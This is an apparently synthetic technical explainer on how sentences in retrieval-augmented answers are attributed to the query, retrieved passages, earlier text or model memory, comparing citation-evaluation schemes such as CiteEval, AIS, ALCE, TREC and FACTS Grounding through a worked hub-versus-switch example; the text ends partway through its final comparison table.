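# Where a generated sentence comes from: attributing it to the query, retrieved passages, earlier text or model memory

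## The four possible sources of a sentence in a generated answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A search component first finds relevant passages in a collection of documents. A language model, which is a program trained to continue text, then receives the question and the passages and writes the answer. Many search assistants work this way, and they often add bracketed numbers to their sentences so that readers can find the source passage for each one.

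A sentence in a generated answer may repeat the question, report a retrieved passage, follow from something earlier in the answer, or draw on what the model retained from its training. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi et al., 2025) labels these sources Query, Retrieval, Response and Model. The source determines whether a citation makes sense for the sentence and whether the reader has anything to check it against.

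### What the model has before it

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and built a retriever that turned the question and every chunk into lists of numbers, then selected the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. A second model, the generator, took the question joined to a retrieved chunk and produced the answer. They trained the two models together. A simpler arrangement puts the passages straight into the prompt, the text given to a model before it generates an answer. In the basic set-up in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contains an instruction to cite passages by number, a few numbered passages and the question. Standard RAG gives no references to its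 sources unless someone builds that in, as *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) points out.

The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the step as

$$r_i \sim p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $C$ is the retrieved context (all the passages, cited or not), $Q$ is the query, and $r_1$ to $r_{i-1}$ are the tokens of the answer so far. When the model starts its fifth sentence, it therefore has the passages, the query and its own first four sentences to work from. It does not have the sixth. An answer can still open with a conclusion and give the grounds for it afterwards, which makes the source of that opening sentence awkward to name.

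The fourth source is in $p$ itself. The model computes its probabilities from its weights, numbers set during training that hold a great deal of information about the world. Parametric knowledge, or model memory, is what a model can state from its weights without reading it in the prompt. It is limited to what the training data covered, which is one reason to add retrieval.

A model can still draw on its memory when it is given retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its documents would have scored zero on these. When their model wrote quiz clues that mentioned Hemingway's novels, one retrieved document dominated the calculation as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but no document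 stood out after the first token. Given only the opening words, the generator completed the title without any documents.

Instructions do not shut memory out either. Xu and colleagues told their models to answer using only the passages, and human annotators still assigned 3.1% of the sentences to model memory. (That figure includes linking phrases with no factual content, so the share of remembered facts is lower.)

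### An invented example

The following case is invented. Someone asks whether a hub or a switch is cheaper for a small office, both being boxes that connect the computers on a local network. The search returns two passages:

- Passage 1: A hub repeats everything it hears.
- Passage 2: A hub costs $20 and lasts one year. A switch costs $30 and lasts three.

The model's answer has six sentences:

- S1: "You are asking whether a hub or a switch is cheaper."
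- S2: "Over three years the switch is cheaper."
- S3: "A hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch directs traffic."
- S4: "A hub costs $20 and lasts one year; a switch costs $30 and lasts three."
- S5: "Three hubs therefore cost $60, twice the price of one switch."
- S6: "Ethernet was developed at Xerox PARC."

Four of these sentences look easy to attribute. S1 only restates the query. S4 repeats Passage 2 almost word for word. S5 adds up the prices in S4, as the word "therefore" signals. S6 is true, but the query, the passages and the earlier sentences don't mention Ethernet or Xerox, so the only remaining source is the model's memory.

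S2 and S3 are harder to label. S2 answers the question, but no passage contains it. A reader can work it out from Passage 2, or take it from S4 and S5, where the model sets out the prices and the sum. But the model had not yet written S4 or S5 when it wrote S2. S3 joins a claim found in Passage 1 with one that nothing in the prompt covers, so any single label would be wrong for one of them. (S3 is modelled on a real sentence about hubs and switches that Xu and colleagues discuss.) Both sentences could reasonably take more than one label, and the choice depends on what the label is for.

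### Why the source matters

A reader can check S4 against Passage 2, but checking S6 requires a new search because nobody can look up a sentence in a model's weights.

In a test by Gao and colleagues, answers from a model's memory were nearly as accurate as answers based on retrieved passages, but much harder to verify. The model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, answered ambiguous factual questions. With five passages in the prompt, its answers contained 40.4% of the expected short answers, and the citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When the model answered from memory and a separate program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, but the attached passages supported only 26.7% of the sentences.

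Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) argue in *Citation Failure* that a model should cite the relevant document even for a fact it could have stated from memory. They note that without complete citations, the reader must either search further or discard an otherwise helpful answer.

The source also matters for scoring. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, gives a sentence a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support it. Any other sentence gets 0, including every sentence without a citation, whatever its content. The answer's score is the average over its sentences. Gao and colleagues concede that a remark like "I'm happy to help" needs no citation, but observe that almost all the sentences models write do.

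If the model cites Passage 2 for S4 and nothing for the other three easy sentences, citation recall is 1/4. No citation could support S1, because no passage is about what this person asked. Citing Passage 2 for S5 might well raise the score, since the passage contains the prices, although the reader would still have to do the sum to check it. Without that citation, restating the question and doing arithmetic both lower the model's score, and it could raise the score by leaving both out.

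Removing S1 and S5 from the count brings recall to 1/2. Xu and colleagues would also remove S6, because no retrieved passage could serve as its citation, and this brings recall to 1. That score is fair to the citations but is a poor guide to the answer as a whole, which still contains a fact that the reader cannot check.

How much this distorts scores depends on the answers. In the 1,200 answers that Xu and colleagues had annotated, 87.0% of sentences were attributed to the retrieved context and 13.0% to the other three sources. The average penalty is therefore probably modest, and larger for answers that contain a lot of reasoning.

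### Entailment

The usual test of whether one text supports another is entailment. A text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if a reader who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. The relation is directional. Passage 2 entails "a hub costs less than a switch to buy", but that sentence does not entail the prices in Passage 2.

Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, contrasts this with the strict notion in linguistics, where A entails B only if B is true in every situation in which A is true. Language-processing research uses a looser standard. The annotation guidelines for an early dataset required the whole hypothesis to follow from the text, but accepted inferences that were very probable without being certain. In one of Poliak's examples, a research team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries. The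 dataset counts this as entailing that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults, even though it could have interviewed some people twice.

A sentence can be true without being entailed by its premise. In another example, the premise is that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true, but the dataset marks the pair as not entailed because the premise doesn't imply it. S6 fails for the same reason.

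S3 fails because the whole hypothesis must follow from the passage, and Passage 1 entails only the first half. The result then depends largely on how much outside knowledge the checker may use. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, report that checks of this kind, by people or by software, are meant to exclude background information from outside the source. But Poliak cites critics who point out that examples in entailment datasets often need world knowledge. A checker who already knows that switches direct traffic might accept S3, while one who is strict about arithmetic might reject S2 because it follows from Passage 2 only after a calculation.

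Automatic checks use either a natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to decide whether one text entails another, or a general language model prompted to make that decision, here called a judge. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters that outputs 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise.

### Support and cause

Entailment shows whether a passage supports a sentence, but not whether the passage influenced the model when it wrote the sentence. Worledge and colleagues found that researchers were using "attribution" to mean both support and influence, and they separated the two meanings.

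Support attribution, also called corroborative attribution, assigns a sentence to a text from which a reader can infer it. The test may be whether the text matches the sentence's wording exactly, paraphrases it or entails it. The result does not depend on the model, so the same texts support a sentence whichever model wrote it.

Causal attribution, also called contributive attribution, assigns a sentence to whatever made the model produce it. The formal definition treats training documents as the sources and uses a counterfactual test, comparing the model with one trained without the document in question. In one version of the test, which works on the output, a document $s$ counts as a cause of the original claim $z$ if $y'$, the output of the model trained without $s$, no longer supports $z$. Suppose that a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without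 $s$ answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", its answer no longer supports the original claim, so $s$ counts as a cause. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", it supports the same claim in different units, so $s$ does not count.

Retraining a large model for each document is infeasible in practice. An appendix to the same paper applies the counterfactual idea to the prompt, where comparing what the model writes with and without a passage takes much less computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built their method on that comparison.

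The two kinds of attribution can give different results. Passage 1 supports the hub half of S3, but a model trained on enough writing about networks might produce the same words with Passage 1 deleted. The passage would then support the sentence without being necessary to produce it. If the model had instead garbled Passage 2 and written that a switch lasts three months, Passage 2 would have led to a sentence that no passage supports. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to argue for causal methods, because a search for support would find nothing, while a causal method would identify the fact that the model got wrong.

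Whether support or cause matters more depends on who is asking. A reader deciding whether to believe S4 needs a source that supports it, which Buchmann and Gurevych see as the purpose of citations. An engineer tracing how "three months" got into the answer needs to know what caused it to appear.

### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Studies of these labels compare a judge's output with a human reference, and compare human annotators with one another. For the first comparison, precision is the share of the sentences given a label by the judge that really have it. Recall is the share of the sentences really having the label that the judge finds. F1 is their harmonic mean,

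$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which stays low if either one is low. If a judge marks S4 and S6 as retrieved, and only S4 is, then precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3.

Recall and precision are also used to measure citations, and *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines them in the same formula. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, as in ALCE. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. Gao and colleagues fail a citation if its passage cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. They also fail every citation on a sentence that its citations do not fully support.

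For agreement between annotators, a raw percentage flatters everyone when one label dominates. If two people handed out labels at random, each giving Retrieval to 87% of sentences as in Xu and colleagues' data, they would still agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the agreement that two annotators reach beyond chance as a fraction of the most they could have reached beyond chance:

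$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

with $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of annotators and for data with gaps. On both measures 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two annotators who agreed on 90% of sentences in data as lopsided as this would have a kappa of only about 0.57.

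## Labelling a sentence by the text that supports it

The reader of a generated answer usually has the answer and the passages it cites, but not the model's weights or a record of how it produced the answer. Checking whether those passages support the answer requires only the text the reader has. Anyone can repeat the check, and two people who disagree can point to the line they read differently. It works equally well for a commercial search assistant whose model outsiders can't inspect and for a summary written by a person.

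Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a 2021 framework, applies this test to a piece of text and its source and gives a yes-or-no answer. CiteEval first assigns a sentence to one of the four possible sources, then rates its citations only if that source is the retrieved passages.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define AIS in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to $P$, $s$".

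In the invented answer about hubs and switches, the first half of S4 passes because "According to Passage 2, a hub costs $20 and lasts one year" is correct. The second half passes in the same way. "According to Passage 2, Ethernet was developed at Xerox PARC" is wrong because that fact, though true, isn't in Passage 2. "According to Passage 2, you are asking whether a hub or a switch is cheaper" makes no sense.

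Many sentences mean little out of context. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old". Before applying the test, an annotator has to expand the reply into a full statement, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Linguists call this kind of paraphrase an explicature. The full definition of AIS therefore has four conditions:

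1. The system provides the source $P$ along with the sentence.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. Its explicature is a declarative sentence that makes sense by itself once the reader knows when the system produced it.
4. "According to $P$" holds for the explicature.

The test allows some reasoning. One passage gives Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. Rashkin and colleagues accept that, according to this passage, he was 25 at the release, although the annotator has to subtract to check it. In a harder example they give, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The annotator must also know that these three films make up the trilogy, and annotators differ in what they know.

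The test is otherwise strict. The source must support everything in the sentence, so a document that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 does not support "late 1904". Annotators ignore whether the source is trustworthy, so a false sentence can pass if its source contains the same error. They also ignore whether the sentence answers the question. Rashkin and colleagues intended other measures to cover both issues.

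They tried the test on conversational answers, news summaries and descriptions of tables, with five annotators for each example. The annotators first judged whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, which might have helped them fill in gaps. Then they saw the source and judged attribution. Pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 92% of the time, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.69 and 0.79.

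Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, and they were stricter than the annotators. Most of the disagreements came from vague wording. In one case, the answer said that John Adams began reading law in 1756, but the matching sentence in the document called him only "adams". Only the annotators accepted the match.

In one of their experiments, annotators judged 87% to 88% of a model's understandable answers attributable to the relevant document when the model had that document in its input. When a version of the model answered without the document, the figure fell to between 22% and 25%. The test clearly distinguishes the two conditions, but the document still supported more than a fifth of the understandable answers from a model that never received it and so could not have been influenced by it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes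 support as necessary rather than sufficient for showing that a passage produced a claim.

A failed test is less informative than a passed one, because harmless remarks fail as well as invented facts. All five annotators marked an answer about the band The Verve as unattributable when it only repeated an earlier turn of the conversation. In another dataset, people wrote conversational replies with Wikipedia text available, and only 15.6% of their replies passed. The writers were free to add their own thoughts, such as "my parents are from kentucky!" Rashkin and colleagues left open how to evaluate systems that mix information with chat.

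### Automating the test

Human judgments of this kind are slow. Even after practice, the annotators spent an average of 73 seconds on each conversational answer and more than four minutes on each summary.

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, replaced the annotator with an NLI model. Their system searches the web for evidence about a finished text and edits the text where the evidence disagrees with it. To measure the result they scored individual sentences, whereas Rashkin and colleagues had judged whole outputs:

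$$\text{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \underset{s \in y}{\text{avg}} \; \max_{e \in A} \; \text{NLI}(e, s)$$

Here $y$ is the text, $A$ is a set of at most five snippets of evidence, and $\text{NLI}(e, s)$ is the probability, according to the NLI model, that snippet $e$ entails sentence $s$. Each sentence gets the score of its highest-scoring snippet. They first rewrote every sentence so that it made sense alone, which serves the same purpose as the explicature.

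The ALCE benchmark, whose first author is a different Gao, joins the cited passages together before checking them. Xu and colleagues write this version as

$$r_i = \text{NLI}(\text{concat}(C_i), R_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the $i$-th sentence of the answer, $C_i$ is the set of passages it cites, and $r_i$ is 1 if the joined passages entail the sentence and 0 if they don't. Joining matters when no single passage is enough. If Passage 2 were two passages, one about hubs and one about switches, neither would entail the whole of S4, but the two together would.

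This formula uses only the sentence and its cited passages, not the question, the uncited passages or the rest of the answer. Xu and colleagues give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", which ALCE checks without working out what "It" refers to. This is a fault in the automatic version, not in AIS itself, since Rashkin and colleagues had their annotators resolve such references and RARR's rewriting step also resolved them.

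Researchers still compare claims with the text they cite, in various ways. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) splits each sentence into smaller claims and checks each one against the sentence's cited documents. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific research, uses a judge that lists the supporting and non-supporting citations for each claim. The judge is instructed to let neighbouring sentences share citations. It is also instructed to skip high-level introductory sentences, which is a first step towards treating sentences differently according to where they come from.

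### Why Xu and colleagues widened the test

CiteEval keeps the idea of support but gives the evaluator more to read:

$$r_i = f_\theta(C_i; S, R, Q)$$

$S$ is the full set of retrieved passages, $R$ is the whole response and $Q$ is the query. $f_\theta$ is whichever model does the rating, and $r_i$ is now a graded score instead of 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues argue that the narrower formula scores some citations too high and others too low, and that it scores some sentences that should not be scored.

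The narrower test can be too generous because any passage that entails the sentence gets full marks. In Xu and colleagues' worked example, someone asks about the significance of Newton's First Law of Motion. The answer explains inertia and cites a passage that seems to come from the script of a science-fiction film. The passage supports the sentence, so it passes. But the search had also returned a physics textbook and a Wikipedia article. Seeing all the passages, the evaluator replaces the script with the textbook, adds Wikipedia for credibility, and rates the original citation 4 out of 5.

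It can also be too harsh, because a passage that supports only part of a sentence gets the lowest precision score, even when the search returned nothing better. Such a citation still gives the reader somewhere to start. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that ALCE's precision measure doesn't account for partial support.

The complaint about generous scores is partly a disagreement over what to measure. Rashkin and colleagues knew that sources vary in quality but deliberately left quality out of the attribution test. CiteEval combines support, source quality and redundancy in one rating. This is closer to how a person might judge a citation, but it makes a low score harder to interpret. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) describes CiteEval as making citation assessment more fine-grained. Its own focus is narrower. It tests whether support is measured consistently when the claim is made more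 forceful and the cited passage stays the same.

The remaining objection concerns sentences that don't come from the passages, such as S1 and S5. In a real example from the RARR experiments, a text gives the height of Mount Wycheproof as 70 metres and that of Everest, which Edmund Hillary climbed, as 8,848 metres. Its conclusion that Mount Wycheproof "would be a breeze" for Hillary follows from the two sentences before it, but a snippet about either mountain alone would not entail it.

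Xu and colleagues point out that earlier metrics either penalised such sentences unintentionally or gave them full marks. They therefore identify where each sentence belongs before rating any citation.

### The four labels

In the annotation guidelines for CiteEval, annotators read all the passages and then place each sentence of the answer under Query, Retrieval, Response or Model. (The main text of the paper speaks of user, retrieval, response and parametric contexts, which are the same four.)

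A Query sentence repeats or rephrases the user's question without adding claims or facts. The simplest example is "You're asking about the significance of Newton's First Law of Motion." In another, someone asks why sounds can seem so loud as they fall asleep, and the answer opens by affirming that people sometimes experience this. This opening is riskier than the Newton sentence because it asserts something the user had only assumed. If someone asked why hubs outlast switches, a sentence affirming that they do could arguably also be labelled Query, even though hubs have the shorter life according to Passage 2.

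The Retrieval label covers sentences "fully or partially supported by the retrieval context", such as the sentence about inertia in the Newton example. The retrieval context means all the passages, so a sentence can be labelled Retrieval even if it has no citation or cites the wrong passage. If the model writes S4 without a citation, S4 is still labelled Retrieval, and the missing citation counts against it.

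A Response sentence derives solely from earlier sentences in the same answer. It must not rely on the query, the passages or anything that comes later. Xu and colleagues list four varieties:

- Mathematical reasoning: "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories".
- Logical reasoning: a conclusion that some planets cannot orbit the Sun in the opposite direction.
- Planning: a remark that the model still needs to find who played Zordon in the original *Power Rangers*.
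- Abstention: "I cannot find an answer from your documents."

The two kinds of reasoning fit the definition well, but the other two categories fit it less well because a model can announce a plan or decline to answer without deriving anything from an earlier sentence.

The Model label is for sentences based solely on the model's own knowledge, which the guidelines define as anything an annotator cannot find in, or reasonably infer from, the query, the passages or the response. One example gives the molecular formula of phenol when the passages mention only its molar mass. Another introduces the rest of the answer by saying that the Washington Redskins went to the Super Bowl "in the following years". Xu and colleagues include such transitions because they treat the model's learned ability to organise an answer as a form of knowledge.

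Annotators can't look inside the model, so defining the Model label by exclusion gives them a workable rule. But this means the label isn't evidence that the model remembered anything. S6 is labelled Model, and a false sentence placing the invention of Ethernet somewhere else would be too. The garbled claim that a switch lasts three months would also be labelled Model, even though the error came from a passage. The label also groups unsupported facts, which a reader might want to check, with transitions that contain nothing to check.

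The definitions of Response and Model require a sentence to come *solely* from one source, while Retrieval requires only partial support from a passage. A sentence that combines a retrieved claim with a remembered one therefore counts as Retrieval.

### What happens after labelling

Annotators rate citations only for Retrieval sentences. They first edit the citations. They can delete one that is misleading, redundant or of lower quality than an available alternative, and they can add one to supply missing evidence, replace a poorer source or increase credibility. Then they rate the original citations from 1 to 5. Non-Retrieval sentences count as not applicable (N/A), and the answer's score is the average over the Retrieval sentences.

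For the four easier sentences in the invented answer, the two schemes compare as follows:

| Sentence | "According to Passage 2, ..." | CiteEval label | Citation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, restating the question | Makes no sense | Query | N/A |
| S4, giving the prices and lifetimes | Holds | Retrieval | 1 to 5 |
| S5, adding up the prices | Holds after a calculation | Response | N/A |
| S6, on the origin of Ethernet | Fails | Model | N/A |

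AIS and CiteEval differ most clearly on S5. AIS permits arithmetic, so S5 could pass with a citation to Passage 2. In CiteEval, S5 resembles the Oreo sentence. S4 already contains every figure that S5 needs, so the model can leave S5 uncited without lowering the score. But Passage 2 contains the same figures, so an annotator who thought S5 relied on the passage could defend the label Retrieval, and the missing citation would then lower the score. It is not obvious that the word "solely" in the definition of Response is enough to decide between the two labels.

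The N/A rule has a drawback, mainly for sentences labelled Model. Suppose the model cited Passage 2 for S6. Under AIS, the narrower test, the citation would fail, as it should. Under a literal reading of the CiteEval guidelines, S6 is still labelled Model, so annotators skip the rating and the answer's score is unaffected, even though the citation would mislead anyone who trusted it.

Xu and colleagues also score answers in two settings. The Full setting includes every sentence that needs a citation and penalises those without one. The Cited setting treats every uncited sentence as N/A, whether or not it needed a citation, because some commercial search engines show users only the passages that the answer cites.

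The choice of setting can change which model scores higher. On the automatic metric, GPT-4o scored 0.949 in the Cited setting and Llama-3-70b scored 0.926, but in the Full setting Llama-3-70b led, 0.909 to 0.898. GPT-4o left about 20% of its sentences uncited on average, compared with 16% for Llama-3-70b.

### CiteBench and its annotators

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, CiteBench, to find out how people would apply the labels. Its human-annotated part uses 100 questions from each of three existing collections. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, ELI5 contains requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and MS MARCO contains questions with passages from Bing's search logs. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70b and Llama-3-8b) answered all 300 questions, using ten passages for each question, which produced 1,200 answers.

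The researchers prompted each model to reason through the question in up to 50 words before giving its final answer, then removed this reasoning. A sentence that relied on a removed step would have no visible support in the answer, so its label might differ from the one it would have received with the reasoning included.

Xu and colleagues first ran three pilot rounds to clear up ambiguities in the categories. Three contracted annotators then independently labelled every answer. Each sentence received the majority label, and its citation score was the average of the three ratings. Annotating the 1,200 answers cost $37,800.

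The labels came out as follows:

| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 87.0% |
| Response | 9.3% |
| Model | 3.1% |
| Query | 0.6% |

The smaller shares are based on few sentences. On the benchmark's larger test set, these four models wrote between 1.8 and 2.4 sentences per answer on average. At that length, the annotated answers would contain about 2,400 sentences, of which only around 15 would be labelled Query and 75 Model. Longer answers have more room for introductions and transitions, so their proportions could be quite different.

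The Response share probably includes many refusals as well as reasoning. About 20% of the MS MARCO questions in the benchmark have no answer in their passages, and the prompt included an instruction to reply "No answer is found" in such cases. If 20 of the 100 sampled questions had no answer and all four models gave that reply, they would have produced 80 one-sentence refusals, roughly a third of the Response sentences.

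The annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.980. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 23% of sentences, so any two annotators disagreed on about one sentence in 200. They agreed less on the citation ratings, with an alpha of 0.774.

This is the best evidence that people can sort sentences by support consistently. The task is arguably easier than AIS, because partial support is enough for the Retrieval label and annotators don't have to look for a single unsupported detail like "late 1904". The pilot rounds must have helped too.

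But the model's citations may also have influenced the annotators, whose guidelines describe the text they were given as containing its citations. When Xu and colleagues later automated the labelling, they removed the citations first, because a bracketed number could bias the judge towards Retrieval and a missing one could bias it the other way. If the citations swayed the human annotators in the same way, some of their agreement came from those citations and not from independent readings of the passages.

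### Automatic labels and their effect on scores

In CiteEval-Auto, the automatic version of the scheme, a language model assigns the labels. One prompt contains the query, all the passages and all the sentences, and the model reasons briefly about each sentence before choosing its label. The model can therefore use the other sentences to work out what a word like "It" refers to, which ALCE's sentence-by-sentence check does not allow.

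Most of the prompt repeats the definitions in the human guidelines, but it adds three rules for ambiguous cases that the printed guidelines do not list as such:

- A sentence that involves both the passages and another source is Retrieval.
- A one-sentence reply that no answer could be found is Response.
- A sentence with support only from later sentences can be Query, Retrieval or Model, but not Response.

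The first and third rules mostly spell out what the definitions imply. The second settles a case that the definition of Response does not really cover. Xu and colleagues may have told their annotators the same things during the pilot rounds, but the printed instructions leave more to individual judgment than the prompt does. With these rules, the judge's decisions about which sentences are N/A closely matched the human decisions.

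After labelling, GPT-4o proposes edits to the citations of the Retrieval sentences. In one method, GPT-4o then chooses a rating from 1 to 5 based on its edits. The other method calculates the rating from the edits with a formula fitted to human ratings, in which a missing citation lowers the rating more than an unnecessary one. CiteEval-Auto combines the two methods. Over whole answers, its scores had a linear correlation of 0.668 with the human ratings, compared with 0.223 for ALCE's citation recall.

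That comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because CiteEval-Auto also uses a different model and a finer scale. Xu and colleagues tested the labels more directly with an ablation, in which they removed the labelling step and let each method rate every sentence. Agreement with the human ratings dropped substantially for both methods.

This confirms that labelling matters for reproducing the human scores, but part of the drop follows from how those scores are calculated. The human rating of an answer is an average over only the sentences that annotators labelled Retrieval. A method without labels also includes restatements, sums and refusals in its average, so it calculates a different quantity from the one it is supposed to match. Any step that removed roughly the same sentences would help, whatever source it assigned to them.

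Independent evidence would have to come from tests with readers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their scores predict how much people trust an answer or how easily people can verify it.

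## Asking only whether a sentence needs a citation

CiteEval uses its four labels only to decide whether to rate a sentence's citations or drop the sentence from the score. An evaluator could skip the labels and decide directly whether the sentence needs a source. Several evaluation schemes do this, but they disagree about which sentences don't need one and how those sentences should affect the score.

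### TREC: no exceptions

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets tasks on which research teams compare their systems. Its 2024 task on RAG required a citation for every sentence. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. An assessor reads a sentence with the first passage it cites and chooses full support (1 point), partial support (0.5) or no support (0). A sentence without citations automatically counts as no support.

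If an answer has $n$ sentences, $m$ of them with at least one citation, and sentence $i$ earns $s_i$ points, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

In Thakur and colleagues' example, one passage partially supports the first of three sentences, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Partial support counts as half, so precision is 1.5 divided by two citations, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5 divided by three sentences, or 0.5. Uncited sentences lower recall but don't change precision.

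The rule does not exempt introductory sentences. A sample answer about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships opens with two general claims, which later sentences illustrate with cited examples. Both opening sentences would score 0 because they have no citations.

TREC has kept the rule. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) repeat it with the same formulas in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) describe the 2026 task rules, which still give uncited sentences a citation recall of 0.

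### LongCite: excusing some sentences

In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) test models that answer questions about long documents and cite individual sentences from them. They note that most answers contain "functional sentences" that need no citation, such as "The proposed method has the following advantages:".

If a sentence has citations, GPT-4o scores it 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited text supports it fully, partially or not at all. If a sentence has no citations, GPT-4o receives the question, the whole answer and the sentence, but not the document, which is too long to include. It then classifies the sentence either as "a factual statement made based on the information in the document", which requires a citation, or as an introductory sentence, a transition sentence, or "a summary, reasoning, or inference based on the previous response".

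An uncited sentence scores 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't. Citation recall is the average score over all sentences, so an uncited transition counts as much as a fact with a perfect citation. Zhang and colleagues instruct the models under test to leave the citation empty for introductions, summaries, reasoning and inferences.

### FACTS Grounding: no citations to score

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, ask whether an answer stays within a supplied document. The answers don't need citations, because the judges look for the supporting text themselves. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven judge prompts and kept the best one for each of three judge models. For two of the three, the best prompt had the judge give every sentence one of four labels:

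- "supported": the document entails the sentence.
- "unsupported": the document does not entail it.
- "contradictory": the document shows that it is false.
- "no_rad": the sentence needs no source, as with a greeting, a question, an opinion or a disclaimer.

The judge must be strict and should choose "unsupported" unless it finds indisputable evidence for or against a sentence. It may use outside knowledge only if that knowledge is trivial. In the prompt's example, the document states only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is labeled "unsupported". "Enjoy your fruit!" is labeled "no_rad".

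An answer fails if it contains a single ungrounded claim. This rule favours answers that make few claims, so Jacovi and colleagues also disqualify an answer if all three judges find that it does not address the request. One of their examples is a summary of wind power that calls it clean and renewable "but it has some challenges too".

Grounding has since become one of four benchmarks in a larger suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the suite, in which another benchmark, Parametric, covers model memory. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), a paper on finding faults in wireless networks, mentions a second version of FACTS with updated judge models and wider coverage.

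### ARGUE: leaving excused sentences out

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) proposes a framework called ARGUE, in which only "substantive" sentences need citations. Introductions, background that reflects the user's request, and summaries of other cited sentences do not. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, a sentence that repeats something from earlier in the report also needs no citation under ARGUE.

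An evaluator can leave sentences that need no citation out of the score, as CiteEval does with its N/A sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) applies the same principle to reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian documents, removing neutral items from both the numerator and the denominator of its precision score.

### Why the simpler question may be enough

An evaluator can decide whether a sentence needs a source without claiming anything about the model's memory. CiteEval's Model label, by contrast, assigns the sentence an origin that nobody has observed. An annotator can decide that S6, the sentence about Ethernet, needs a source just by noticing that it states a fact.

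Asking only whether a sentence needs a citation also avoids some disputes, such as whether a refusal to answer fits CiteEval's Response label, because hardly anyone would think a refusal needs a citation.

Asking only whether a sentence needs a citation is arguably also closer to what readers want. CiteEval drops S6, the unsourced claim about Xerox PARC, from the score, but a reader might expect the score to reflect it. TREC and FACTS Grounding both penalise S6.

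TREC's version also saves human assessors work. In 2024 they made nearly 11,000 judgments on 36 questions, even though they checked only the first citation of each sentence. They didn't have to decide which uncited sentences needed a citation, so they couldn't make mistakes in that decision.

### The example answer under each rule

Suppose the model gives two citations, Passage 1 for S3 and Passage 2 for S4. Passage 1 supports only the half of S3 about the hub. The ARGUE column keeps the half mark for partial support to make the totals easier to compare.

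| Sentence | TREC recall | LongCite recall | ARGUE's exclusion | FACTS label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, restating the question | 0 | 1 | Left out | no_rad |
| S2, the switch is cheaper | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or left out | supported |
| S3, hubs and switches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | unsupported |
| S4, prices and lifetimes | 1 | 1 | 1 | supported |
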